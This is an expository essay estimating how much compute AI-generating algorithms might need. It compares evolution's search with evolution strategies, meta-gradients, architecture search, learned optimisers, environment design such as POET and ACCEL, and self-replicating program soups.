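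Cotra's stronger evidence is that AI had made substantial progress on abilities that natural selection strongly optimised, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with a tiny fraction of evolution's compute. Zador, by contrast, wrote in 2019 that nobody could build a machine that builds a nest or stalks prey, and that AI couldn't approach a four-year-old in language or reasoning. AI has since far overtaken four-year-olds at reasoning, so a list of missing abilities is a poor guide to how much compute they need. But the systems that did this learned from human writing, so their success doesn't show how much compute a search without human writing would need.

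According to Cotra, a broader comparison of technology with nature by the AI researcher Paul Christiano found that human-made artefacts typically use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts, and take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to manufacture. Cotra treated training a brain-like system as a kind of manufacturing. These figures compare finished products rather than the searches that designed them, but they are a reason not to assume that engineers will always do better than nature.

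### Whether the waste was useful

Diversity, harmless mutations and roundabout routes may be part of the reason evolution succeeded, although the case for large savings treats them as inefficiencies. Selection can act only on differences. The mathematical essay *information geometry 16* shows that the square of the rate at which a population learns equals the variance of its fitness, so a population of identical animals learns nothing, however strict the test. Hledík and colleagues point out that in animal breeding and genetic algorithms, increasing selection beyond some optimum brings faster progress at first but less in the long run, because it removes variation that later generations would have needed. An outer loop that keeps only its highest scorers could therefore need fewer candidates early on but get stuck later.

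Mutations with no immediate effect may matter too. The effect of changing one letter of a genome often depends on other letters, so a neutral mutation can make a later one useful when it would otherwise have been harmful. This gives a population routes past some local optima. A designer who removed neutral mutations to save compute might also remove those routes.

Clune borrowed the example of breeding bacteria by IQ test from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, who object to selecting directly for intelligence. They argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble it. The vacuum tube was essential to early electronic computers, but its developers were not trying to build a computer. A search that selects for resemblance to the goal would discard such steps.

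Suppose the outer loop scores the toy robot by how close it ends up to the exit, and the exit is just behind a wall. A controller that drives into the wall gets a high score. One that heads the other way, towards the only door, gets a low score until it can complete the whole route. The search therefore keeps the first controller and refines the way it drives into the wall. More compute wouldn't help much, because the mistake is in the fitness function. A short test of intelligence could mislead the search in the same way, by favouring good reflexes over slow learning.

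These are good reasons to doubt the largest savings, but they don't show that an AI-GA must repeat all of evolution's search. Designers can reward diversity of behaviour without simulating all the worms on a planet. If a mutation leaves a network's behaviour unchanged, a computer can often detect that and keep the mutation without testing the network again. A series of tests, each slightly harder than the last, could guide a search that begins with capable learners, as Shulman and Bostrom suggested. Choosing the intermediate tests is difficult because nobody knows which early abilities lead to general intelligence.

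Parasites show how hard it is to decide which parts of evolution's search were unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom count the race between parasites and immune systems as effort spent on something other than intelligence. But many biologists think parasites are one of the main reasons sex persists, because mixing genes produces offspring that parasites haven't adapted to. In MacKay's model, this mixing raises the information gained per generation from one bit to thousands in a large genome. If both ideas are right, the race with parasites helped to maintain sex, one of the most efficient parts of evolution's search. An engineer can get the same benefit without parasites by writing recombination into the outer loop, but only because biologists had already worked out what recombination does.

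## Cheaper outer-loop optimisers and cheaper evaluations

Recombination is one way to get more improvement out of each test. Modern search methods get even more by using the scores of past candidates to choose which changes to make next. Other methods reduce the compute each test needs. Researchers have measured both kinds of saving in searches for architectures and learning rules, the first two of Clune's pillars, and some reported savings reach five orders of magnitude.

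### Why random changes are expensive

The toy robot's controller has ten million parameters. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to these parameters raise its score fastest. With so many dimensions, a random mutation is nearly all at right angles to the gradient. Only about 1/√d of the mutation's length lies along the gradient, where d is the number of parameters. For the robot, that is about 1/3,200 of the length, and half the time this part points opposite to the gradient.

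An evolution strategy pools many random changes to estimate the gradient. It makes slightly altered copies of the current network, scores them, and moves the network towards the alterations that scored well. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, a study of one such method, give the exact error when the score changes in proportion to the parameters over the range of the alterations:

relative squared error = (d + 1) / n

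Here n is the number of random alterations, and the strategy tests each one both as it is and reversed. An error of 1 means the noise is as large as the gradient. Reaching that error takes about as many alterations as there are parameters, because each alteration has one component along the gradient and d − 1 others that only add noise. For the robot this means 20 million evaluations, or 2×10^22 FLOP, for a single step. Backpropagation works backwards through a network to find the effect of every parameter at once, and takes only about three times as much compute as running the network. But it needs a score that changes smoothly with each parameter and a known formula for every stage.

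A much noisier estimate is still useful if the search takes small steps and lets the noise average out. When the score curves equally in every direction, the best step from n alterations gains about n/(n + d) as much as a step along the exact gradient, so a thousand alterations of the robot's controller make about a ten-thousandth of the progress the exact gradient would. As long as n is well below d, progress per step is roughly proportional to n, so many small generations need about as many evaluations as a few large ones, and larger populations shorten the search without reducing its compute.

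The effective dimension can be far smaller than d, because noise does harm only in directions where the score curves. If the score depended on only a hundred directions out of ten million, errors in the rest would change nothing, and a few hundred alterations would give a good estimate. In general, the effective dimension is the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest curvature. Trained networks tend to have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones, so their effective dimension can be orders of magnitude below their number of parameters.

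### Evolution strategies for large networks

Until recently, hardware also limited the scale of evolution strategies. If every candidate has its own altered copy of each weight matrix, the chip spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduced EGGROLL, a method that avoids this. It alters an m × n matrix by adding the product of a column of m random numbers and a row of n random numbers, so each candidate needs only m + n new numbers instead of m × n. The chip multiplies by the shared weights for the whole population at once, then adds a small correction for each candidate. With large populations, this made training billion-parameter models about a hundred times faster and reached up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model without training it.

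These changes are very restricted, but the restriction reduces accuracy only slightly. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that it raises the variance of the estimate by only 0.098 percent for a square matrix 4,096 wide. They also constructed an artificial case where the method moves away from the best solution, though this can't happen if the score is a quadratic function of the parameters.

EGGROLL gets its hundredfold speedup by reducing the time the chip spends idle, which hardly changes the search's FLOP count. Each candidate still needs nearly the same arithmetic, and the search needs just as many candidates. Kaya and Hashemi reduced the number of evaluations by comparing each candidate with the average of the others instead of with its own reversed copy. This halves the squared error for a given number of evaluations, so the search needs half as many to reach the same error.

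The number of evaluations a search needs depends heavily on where it starts. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch with populations ranging from two to 1,048,576. The largest population reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a transformer of the same depth and width trained by backpropagation, but it used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The smallest population did much worse on the same data. A network of that shape has only a few million parameters, so the largest population was not far below the number of parameters. The true ratio of GPU-hours may be higher than 180, because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, which suits transformers poorly.

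Fine-tuning a trained model took far fewer evaluations per parameter. On a benchmark of school maths problems, the group adjusted a model with seven billion parameters using 8,192 candidates in each of 260 updates, or about two million evaluations. If the effective dimension had been seven billion, all 260 updates together would have made less than a thousandth of the progress of one exact gradient step. Yet the method beat GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the same hardware. Pretraining had presumably given the model most of the abilities it needed, so only a few directions mattered. An AI-GA that starts from scratch would lack those abilities, as the small language model did, so it would probably need more evaluations per parameter.

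### Gradients through a whole lifetime

An outer loop can also backpropagate through a candidate's entire training. The result, called a meta-gradient, shows how the final score would change if the learning rule or the starting weights were slightly different.

The calculation needs the intermediate results of every training step. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) explains that a simple program's memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the robot updated its ten million parameters at each of its 500,000 steps in a building, storing a copy of them for every step, at four bytes per parameter, would take 20 terabytes, about 250 times the memory of an H100. A program can save memory by storing only some of the steps and recomputing the others, but this takes more FLOP.

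Kemaev and colleagues changed the order in which the program computes the derivatives, so it no longer has to store the results of the inner backward pass. This cut active memory by up to 95 percent and running time by up to 25 percent, so the method mainly helps fit larger problems onto a chip. They left open whether meta-gradients work well for networks with billions of parameters.

Researchers usually shorten the calculation by going back through only a limited number of steps. This biases the outer loop, because the derivatives leave out any benefit that appears later. Going back through the whole lifetime removes the bias but often gives useless derivatives, since a tiny change early in training can lead to a very different network at the end.

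Many researchers therefore use evolution strategies for the outer loop and backpropagation only inside it. Evolution strategies test many altered learning rules, which averages over the erratic effects of small changes. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025) used persistent evolution strategies, a version that scores short segments of training without the usual bias. The method keeps a running total of all the alterations that have affected a learner so far and credits each new segment's score to that total, so an early alteration still gets credit for a late benefit.

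Random alterations are practical here because d is the number of parameters in the learning rule, which can be much smaller than the learner. A learning rule with a few thousand parameters can update a network with a billion weights by applying the same rule to every weight.

### Architecture search and its vanishing costs

Architecture search has the best-documented reduction in compute. In 2017 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google published a search in which one network proposed architectures for another. The program trained each proposed network until it stopped improving, then used its accuracy to adjust the proposing network. According to *Scalable Reinforcement Learning-based Neural Architecture Search* (2024), the search used 800 GPUs for 28 days.

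Two later searches, NASNet and AmoebaNet, looked for a small block of layers that designers could repeat to build a full network, which left far fewer possibilities to explore. Progressive NAS added a surrogate, a fast model that learns from the candidates already tested and predicts how well untested ones will score, so that the search trains only the most promising. Progressive NAS used about a tenth as many GPU-days as NASNet, and its best network made slightly fewer errors on ImageNet (25.8 percent instead of 26.0). But a surrogate needs enough full evaluations to learn from, and it is least reliable for candidates unlike those it was trained on, which are the ones an open-ended search is mainly meant to find.

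Weight sharing reduced compute further. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (2018) introduced ENAS, which treats every candidate as part of one large network. Candidates that contain the same connection share its weight, so training one partly trains many others. The search can then score a new candidate by switching on its part of the large network. Another method, DARTS, gives each architectural option an adjustable strength, improves the strengths by gradient descent, and then keeps the strongest options.

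| Search | Reported hardware and time | GPU-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoph and Le | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 22,400 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 GPUs for 7 days | 3,150 |
| NASNet | 450 GPUs for 3–4 days | 1,350–1,800 |
| Progressive NAS | 100 GPUs for 1.5 days | 150 |
| DARTS | Reported in GPU-days | 4 |
| ENAS | 1 GPU for under 16 hours | under 0.7 |
| GDAS | 1 GPU for under 4 hours | 0.17 |

The DARTS figure comes from *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), and the AmoebaNet, Progressive NAS and GDAS figures come from *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019). From the first search to the last, GPU time fell by a factor of about 130,000. The reduction in FLOP is several times smaller because later GPUs were faster. Searches have stayed cheap. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), where language models propose the designs, a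 search on the image benchmark CIFAR-100 cost $37.

Weight sharing saves less when candidates learn by acting. *Differentiable Architecture Search for Reinforcement Learning* notes that part of the time then goes to simulating the environment, which sharing weights between networks does not speed up.

Results from random search cast doubt on how much these methods contributed. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) estimated that weight sharing cut the GPU time needed to score one image-recognition architecture 300-fold, from four hours to 0.8 minutes. It also tested ASHA, which picks architectures at random, trains them briefly, and gives more training to those that do well. ASHA did almost as well as DARTS with roughly the same total compute.

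*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) found a clearer advantage for weight sharing. A standard search took as much compute as fully training four to eight random networks, and a longer one as much as 15 to 30. Weight sharing still found better networks than random search did with 20 to 50 networks. This suggests that the standard searches need at least a few times less compute than random search. The difference could be larger, because the experiment stopped random search before it caught up.

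Random search probably did well because people had built the search spaces from components known to perform well, so most candidates were decent networks and the best were only a little better. The factor of 130,000 is therefore a reduction in the compute needed to choose among good designs. In a search for general AI, nearly all candidates would be useless, and a few dozen random ones would probably all fail.

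### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights. Most training uses a hand-designed optimiser such as Adam. In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to do this instead. For each group of weights, a larger network sets up many tiny networks, each with two layers of four units, which calculate the change to each weight.

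The outer loop used evolution strategies and trained every learner to completion before scoring the optimiser. It ran on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for about four weeks, or roughly 4,000 TPU-months. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) puts this at about ten times GPT-3's training compute, which would be about 3×10^24 FLOP. The real figure is probably lower, because even TPU v4 chips would have to run at peak speed the whole time to reach it.

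VeLO trained networks faster than Adam with a tuned step size on all 83 small test tasks, and more than four times as fast on about half of them. The advantage disappeared on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. Very few of its training tasks were even 5 percent of that size. On a language model with eight billion parameters, it did worse than an untuned standard optimiser. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must also be given the number of training steps in advance.

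Later learned optimisers needed far less training. Celo took 24 GPU-hours, and Celo2 took 4.5. Celo2's outer loop used only four image-classification tasks, with very small networks and images shrunk to eight by eight pixels. Celo2 remained stable when training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a million times larger than anything in its outer loop, and beat both VeLO and a tuned Adam. It also trained an image model for 50,000 steps, although the runs in its outer loop had lasted at most 2,000.

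That is more than five orders of magnitude fewer chip-hours than VeLO took, with better results on large models. It is the best evidence so far that a small test that needs little compute can produce a learning rule that works on large problems. But Celo2 learned a smaller part of the optimiser's job. Its users have to tune the step size by hand, while VeLO set its own, and its method of rescaling updates comes from Muon, a strong hand-designed optimiser. The 4.5 hours also exclude the many variants its designers tried before settling on the final recipe, which amounted to a kind of outer loop run by people.

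Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, improved Celo2 by changing how its outer loop uses compute. Normally each training run starts from a fresh network, so the outer loop keeps training the optimiser on the early steps long after it handles them well. Their method often starts instead from a saved point late in an earlier run, near where progress stopped. Because the late stages are unstable, it also trains the optimiser to imitate a hand-designed one at first. The whole process took less than seven hours on an H100. The resulting optimiser beat Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but did worse than Muon at 1.3 billion.

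### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the learning rule must also specify what an agent should predict, such as how much reward an action will eventually bring. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in 2020, showed that an outer loop could discover both what to predict and how to learn from the predictions. The outer loop used simple training environments such as grid worlds, but the resulting rule also worked on Atari video games.

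DeepMind scaled this up in DiscoRL, a system published in *Nature* in 2025 and summarised in *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025). A large population of agents plays different games, all learning by the same rule. The rule is a neural network that sets targets for each agent's actions and for a set of predictions whose meaning is not fixed in advance. Meta-gradients adjust the rule to make the agents score higher.

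The first version, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games and worked well on two other collections of games without further training. Disco103 learned from all three collections and was then tested on unfamiliar games, including NetHack and the puzzle game Sokoban. Across these benchmarks, the rules beat or roughly matched the best hand-designed ones. They also worked for agents with many more parameters than the agents used to discover them, and improved as the number and variety of training games grew.

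*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 TPU v3 cores 60 hours. At 40 percent of their peak speed, they would have performed about 10^22 FLOP, a little less than an H100 does in a year. That is a hundredth of the compute needed to run one agent for a human lifetime at Cotra's estimate for the brain. The inner loops were much shorter than a human lifetime, and the agents were much smaller than a brain.

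Gaspard tried the same procedure with only 616 GPU-hours and sixteen randomly generated games in place of the human-designed ones. The discovered rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 games he tested, but on the six human-designed games it did worse than DQN, a hand-designed method from 2015. Because the compute and the games both changed, the experiment can't show which one limited the rule's performance.

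Disco103 itself lost to DQN on four of those six games. The test used small agents that took numbers as input and learned for only four million steps, whereas Disco103 was discovered using agents that took images as input and learned for 20 to 200 million steps. In all these tests, agents learned alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) treats as an open question how well such a rule works when a teammate is also learning, which would matter for an AI-GA that trains populations of interacting agents.

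### What a short test misses

A smaller, shorter test can add noise to the ranking of candidates. Suppose an outer loop gives 100 random candidates the full test and keeps the best. If scores follow a bell curve, the winner is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If the loop instead uses a reduced test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the full ones, selection gains only half as much. To be equally good, the winner must then be about five standard deviations above the mean on the reduced test, which takes about 2.5 million candidates. The reduced test therefore saves compute only if it uses less than 1/25,000 as much per candidate as the full test.

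With a 300-fold saving in compute, as estimated for weight sharing on images, the low-compute test breaks even if its correlation with the full test is about 0.6. Designers can recover some of the loss by running the full test on the finalists. But they can measure the correlation only by running both tests on many candidates. *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* compared searches with and without its most aggressive form of sharing only in the smallest of its three search spaces, because the other two were too large to search without it. The two kinds of search reached similar accuracy.

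A short test can also consistently misjudge certain kinds of candidates, and testing more of them doesn't correct that. On a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, GREMLIN's agents had learned almost nothing after 500,000 steps, but four out of five reached the goal by four million. An outer loop with a limit of 500,000 steps would have rated the rule as useless on this task. VeLO sometimes makes little progress for much of a run and then improves sharply just before the end. It could learn this strategy because Metz and colleagues used complete training runs and scored only the final result.

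A proxy can still be useful despite such biases. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimiser that was trained on runs of 160 steps and still worked when training language models for 100,000 steps. Short tests may suit optimisers unusually well, since a sensible way to change a weight is much the same early and late in training. They are less likely to work for abilities whose benefits appear only late, such as patient exploration.

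No published test has shown any of these savings at frontier scale. Huang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on ten billion words and word fragments, which takes about 8×10^19 FLOP, a six-millionth of the compute used in the largest known training run. EGGROLL has fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model, but the run used only 32 GPUs for 12 hours, or roughly 5×10^20 FLOP. The architecture searches in the ImageNet comparison produced image classifiers with about five million parameters. Frontier labs reveal little about how they train their models, so some may use learned optimisers privately. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues still described hand-designed optimisers as the dominant choice in practice.

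## Cheaper environments, and whether compute is what artificial evolution lacks

Clune's third pillar, the search for training environments, may need more compute than the other two. A computer has to simulate each candidate's environment for as long as the candidate trains in it. An AI-GA that generates its own environments will also produce many that teach nothing, because either every candidate masters them at once or none makes progress. If only one environment in a hundred is useful and the outer loop can't identify which, the AI-GA wastes 99 percent of its training.

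An outer loop can save compute by choosing its environments better, and programmers can save more by reducing the compute each simulated second takes. But artificial evolution has often stopped producing anything new while the computers were still running, which suggests that some of these systems lacked something other than compute.

### POET step by step

Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested Clune's obstacle-course algorithm on a simulated two-legged robot that walks from left to right. A few numbers describe each course, such as the width of its gaps, the height of its stumps and the roughness of the ground. Each course has its own small neural network, which controls the robot there. POET starts with flat ground and an untrained network, then repeats four steps:

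1. It creates new courses by copying a course whose network already reaches the far end and slightly changing the copy's numbers. One round can produce 512 copies.
2. It filters the copies by running a network on each. It discards any on which the network scores below 50 (too hard) or above 300 (too easy), and gives priority to those least like earlier courses. At most 20 courses stay active, and the oldest make way for new ones.
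3. It trains the network on each active course with an evolution strategy, which tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network for every update.
4. At intervals it tries each network on the other courses, both as it is and after one training update. If the visitor beats the network already there, it takes over the course.

The filter saves far more compute than it uses. Trying 512 new courses once each takes 512 attempts, the same as one training update on one course. Wang and colleagues called a course "extremely challenging" if its stumps, gaps and roughness were all well beyond those in a standard hard version of the task. POET took about 2,200 updates, or 1.1 million attempts, to solve such a course. Rejecting one hopeless course before training starts therefore saves enough attempts to test a great many new ones.

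Transfers were also essential, since POET solved no extremely challenging courses with them switched off. POET tested networks from other courses on a given course roughly 19,000 times, and about half the time one of them replaced the course's current network. In one case, a network had learned to shuffle across flat ground in a crouch, and 3,000 more iterations of training did not get it to stand up. A copy of it was transferred to a course with stumps, where it learned to stand so that it could jump. When POET moved that copy back to the flat course, it walked faster and more efficiently than the crouching network ever had.

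Training directly on POET's harder courses failed too. On three of them, the best scores from five attempts were between 14 and 40, while a solution needed 230. The robots had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid the penalty for falling. Wang and colleagues also tried training a network on a series of steadily harder courses leading to each target, with as many training updates as POET had used. This often worked for the easiest targets but not for the hard ones. POET's indirect route therefore saved compute, but the amount is unknown because the other methods never solved the hard courses.

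Each run took about ten days on 256 processor cores, and nearly all of that compute went to simulating the courses and coordinating the work. The robot's network has only about 2,800 parameters, so it needs about 5,600 FLOP per time step. Training took about 2.6×10^8 attempts (25,200 iterations, 20 courses and 512 copies), and the training updates for transfers added perhaps another 1.8×10^8. At no more than 2,000 time steps per attempt, the networks used at most 5×10^15 FLOP in total. Even if each core managed only a billion operations a second, the whole run would have used about 2×10^17, so the networks accounted for at most about 2 percent.

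### Choosing environments by what they teach

POET's limits of 50 and 300 suit this robot's scoring system, and a different task would need different limits. Later methods replace them with regret, the gap between the best possible score in an environment and the agent's score. Regret is zero in an impossible environment, where the best possible score is no better than the agent's, and in one the agent has mastered. High regret therefore points to things the agent could learn but hasn't yet.

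Nobody knows the best possible score in a newly invented environment, so these methods have to estimate it. PAIRED, from 2020, trains a second agent alongside the first and uses the difference between their scores. A teacher network learns to design environments that widen this difference. The teacher is hard to train because it gets feedback only after making many design choices, and the second agent also takes compute.

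Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates environments at random instead of using a teacher. It keeps those with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. It estimates regret from how far the rewards exceeded the agent's own predictions, so it doesn't need a second agent either. But random sampling rarely produces a useful environment once the agent is good and the environments have many parts.

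*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) combined PLR's filter with POET's mutations. Its method, ACCEL, makes small edits to environments that had high regret, tests the results, and keeps those with high regret. This works if a small edit usually changes regret only slightly, so that one useful environment leads to many others. In one test, replacing the edits with new random mazes cut the agent's average success on unfamiliar mazes from 79 to 58 percent.

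ACCEL reportedly matched the difficulty of POET's courses with far fewer time steps. The paper's introduction puts the number at under 0.05 percent of POET's, but its results section puts it at under 0.5 percent. The step counts support the larger figure. ACCEL used 2.07 billion steps, which is about 0.4 percent of the as many as 500 billion that POET used in its training attempts alone. The saving is therefore a few hundredfold.

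However, the saving is not for the same result. Parker-Holder and colleagues did not rerun POET, and they matched the difficulty of the courses rather than the skill of the robots. ACCEL's robot solved 12 percent of newly generated extremely challenging courses. On recreations of six of POET's hardest courses, its average success ranged from 0 to 12 percent. The recreations were somewhat harder than the originals, because each POET network had practised on one exact layout while ACCEL's robot met a new layout every time. POET also produced up to 20 specialists at once, whereas ACCEL trained one generalist.

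Part of the reduction in compute also comes from the training algorithm rather than the environments. ACCEL trained its robot with PPO, a gradient-based method, while POET's evolution strategy needed 512 attempts for every update. The comparison with PLR is fairer, since both methods used PPO and about two billion steps. On a set of walking tests, ACCEL's robot reached nearly 75 percent of the maximum performance, almost three times as much as PLR's. This is strong evidence for choosing and editing environments carefully, although it doesn't show how much more training PLR would have needed to catch up.

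### Cheaper worlds

Since POET used so little compute on its networks, a faster simulator would have helped it much more than a more efficient network. Researchers have usually simulated environments on ordinary processors and run the agent on an AI chip. The two exchange data at every step, which leaves the chip idle much of the time. Brax, a 2021 simulator for jointed robots, runs the world on the chip as well, thousands of copies at a time. Craftax, from 2024, does the same for a survival game, and its version of an older game called Crafter runs up to 250 times as fast as the original. Kinetix, also from 2024, applies the idea to two-dimensional physics puzzles and trains one agent on tens of millions of generated tasks.

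As with EGGROLL, much of this speedup comes from using the hardware better, so a 250-fold gain in speed cuts FLOP by less than 250-fold. The speedup also depends on the worlds being simple, because a chip runs thousands of copies efficiently only if they all perform the same operations at the same time. When a robot in one copy falls into a gap, the chip may have to run the calculations for falling in all of them. An open-ended search would eventually need worlds with many kinds of events, and those would lose some of the speedup.

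Another approach is to generate training data directly, without simulating a world. The artificial digits that sped up learning in Clune's 2019 paper came from a Generative Teaching Network. One network generates examples, a student network learns from them, and the student is tested on real digits. A meta-gradient through the student's training then improves the generator. The resulting images looked nothing like digits to a person, so useful training data need not resemble the world. But this procedure needs a target task on which to test the student.

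Learned world models instead imitate the world's appearance. They are neural networks trained on a great deal of video to predict what an agent will see after each action. With Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, a designer can create an environment by describing it in writing instead of programming it. A user can move through the resulting scene in real time, at 24 frames a second, and it stays consistent for a few minutes.

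But if one such stream fully occupies an H100 running at 40 percent of its peak, each generated second takes 4×10^14 FLOP, nearly 60,000 times what the toy robot's simulator uses. That would add only 40 percent to the compute needed to run a candidate as large as a human brain, although a bigger world model would need several chips and could again use more compute than the candidate. World models are therefore a poor choice for searches over small agents but a plausible one for large agents. Even then, a world that stays consistent for only minutes can't test an ability whose benefits take months to appear, and using a model trained on videos is another way of starting from human data.

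### How rich the world has to be

Shulman and Bostrom preferred a purpose-built environment to an imitation of nature, partly because a well-designed test might measure an organism's competence in far fewer operations than it takes to simulate its brain for a natural lifespan. They pointed out that AI programs already worked in very abstract worlds, such as symbolic mathematics.

They also imagined a sceptic who insists that general intelligence will evolve only in a world much like our ancestors'. Clune is not a sceptic, but he gives a good reason to take the worry seriously. An agent that plays Go against itself will never learn to drive or write poetry, however long it plays, because Go requires neither. He thinks the same limit has held back decades of research on evolving virtual creatures, which could adapt to one another but lived in worlds where people had fixed everything else.

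Clune's argument requires varied environments, and variety takes much less compute than realism. For example, the original POET could only vary the sizes of a few kinds of obstacle. *Enhanced POET* (2020) kept the physics just as crude but replaced the list of sizes with a small neural network that generates the ground point by point. This network can grow during the search, so in principle it can produce a landscape of any shape.

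The researchers compared the two versions by counting courses that were new to every agent so far, were neither too easy nor too hard, and were later solved by the system. The original POET kept pace at first but levelled off after about 20,000 iterations, when it ran out of new combinations of obstacles. The new version kept adding courses at a nearly constant rate until its runs ended at 60,000 iterations.

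The added variety required more compute. With no fixed list of obstacles, the program needed another way to tell whether a course was new, so it compared how all the agents ranked on it. On the original courses, this took 82 percent more training steps than the hand-made measure of novelty, although a stricter rule for transfers saved about 20 percent. A full run took 12 days on 750 cores, about three and a half times the processor time of the original, but the search got past a limit that no number of extra iterations would have removed.

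### Why artificial evolution stops

Artificial-life researchers had seen this kind of plateau long before POET. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, short programs copy themselves, with occasional errors, and compete for memory and processor time. Ray wrote the first program by hand. Its descendants included parasites that exploited other programs and, as *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes, programs that lived in symbiosis. Avida, a later system, gives programs extra processor time for performing useful calculations. Both systems produced surprising behaviour, but nothing like the continuing growth in complexity seen on Earth.

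Clune thinks these systems stalled because their fixed surroundings gave them nothing new to adapt to. The rival explanation is that the runs were far too small. A 1990 computer running ten million instructions a second would have needed nearly four months to execute 10^14 instructions, while Cotra's estimate for evolution is 10^41 FLOP. Life on Earth also went through very long periods with little visible change. If important innovations are rare, a small simulated world can seem to have stopped evolving even though a longer run would produce the next one.

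The two explanations predict different results for larger runs. If an ingredient is missing, a world a thousand times larger should level off at about the same complexity, whereas if compute is missing, it should reach noticeably greater complexity. A single run that levels off is consistent with both explanations, so researchers would have to run the same system at several very different sizes to tell them apart.

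POET plateaued because of a missing ingredient, but compute began to matter once Enhanced POET supplied it. Beyond 30,000 iterations, Enhanced POET produced new courses slightly more slowly, because harder courses took more training before their networks were good enough for the courses to be copied. An open-ended search that keeps producing harder problems should need more and more compute per problem. The original POET was tiny by current standards. Even if each core did ten billion operations a second, a run used about 2×10^18 operations, roughly what an H100 does in an hour and a half. Nobody knows what the method would produce with a billion times more compute.

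### Programs that copy themselves

Tierra and Avida both began with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) showed that such programs can arise from random code, with no fitness function and very little compute.

Their main experiment used a "soup" of 131,072 random 64-byte strings. The computer repeatedly picked two strings, joined them end to end and ran the result as a program. The language, BFF, has only ten instructions, which move along the string, change bytes, copy them and repeat. Because a program and its data share a string, running a pair usually rewrote both strings. The computer then cut the pair in two and put the halves back. A string reproduced when it happened to copy itself over its partner.

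In 40 percent of runs, self-copying programs had taken over the soup within 16,000 rounds. If every string takes part once per round, 16,000 rounds require at most 9×10^12 instructions. In another experiment, which used a different language, Forth, and one long shared string, good replicators usually appeared after about 180 billion instructions, or 60 seconds on eight processor threads.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded, for two main reasons, that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. First, replicators took over in about half of the runs with no random mutations. Second, they took over in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 rounds, which suggested that few had been there from the start. However, the researchers could detect replicators only after they had spread through the soup, so the experiment could not separate how often replicators appear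 from how often they survive. Even when the researchers planted a working replicator, it took over within 128 rounds only 22 percent of the time.

A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, separated these questions and reached the opposite conclusion. In *BFF*, they built a detector that runs a program against random strings several times in a row and checks whether the copies still match. They then counted how many programs each method had to test before finding a replicator.

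| Method | Programs tested, on average |
| --- | --- |
| Random strings, all bytes equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Interacting programs in a soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, half the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one helpful byte value made more common | 94,000 |

The helpful value makes it easier for copying to start at the right distance, exactly one string further along. Interaction was about six times better than plain random sampling, but two simple human choices made random sampling 300 times better. With the best mix of bytes, even changing just one byte in 200 per round, instead of drawing whole new strings, found replicators sooner than the soup did. Knierim and colleagues also stopped programs from building long copied sequences out of shorter ones. Replicators still appeared but no longer took over, so interaction is what allows them to spread.

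This is a small example of Clune's bet that the right ingredients can replace a great deal of search. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also tried the experiment with SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, and saw no replicators after billions of executions. Hand-written replicators spread quickly once added, so the difficulty was in finding one. The shortest the group could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, only one random string in 10^60 would work. Many of the bytes can probably vary, so the real odds are better. In BFF, the odds are about one in 29 million, roughly the same as getting three bytes exactly right. No plausible increase in compute would close a gap that large, but changing the language does.

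None of this is much direct evidence of how much compute general AI needs. An AI-GA can copy its candidates with a single command, and Cotra's estimate starts with neurons, which appeared long after replication began. It matters more whether replicators go on to acquire other abilities.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, rewarded programs in the soup for calculating polynomials. They divided about half a million random 32-byte programs among 32 separate grids, each with its own polynomial. The programs were in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor with no multiplication instruction. A program that gave the right answer for three inputs became more likely to interact with another, but it still had to copy itself. Over a million rounds, checking the answers took at most 8×10^14 instructions,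 or about three days of computing at the speed of the Forth experiment.

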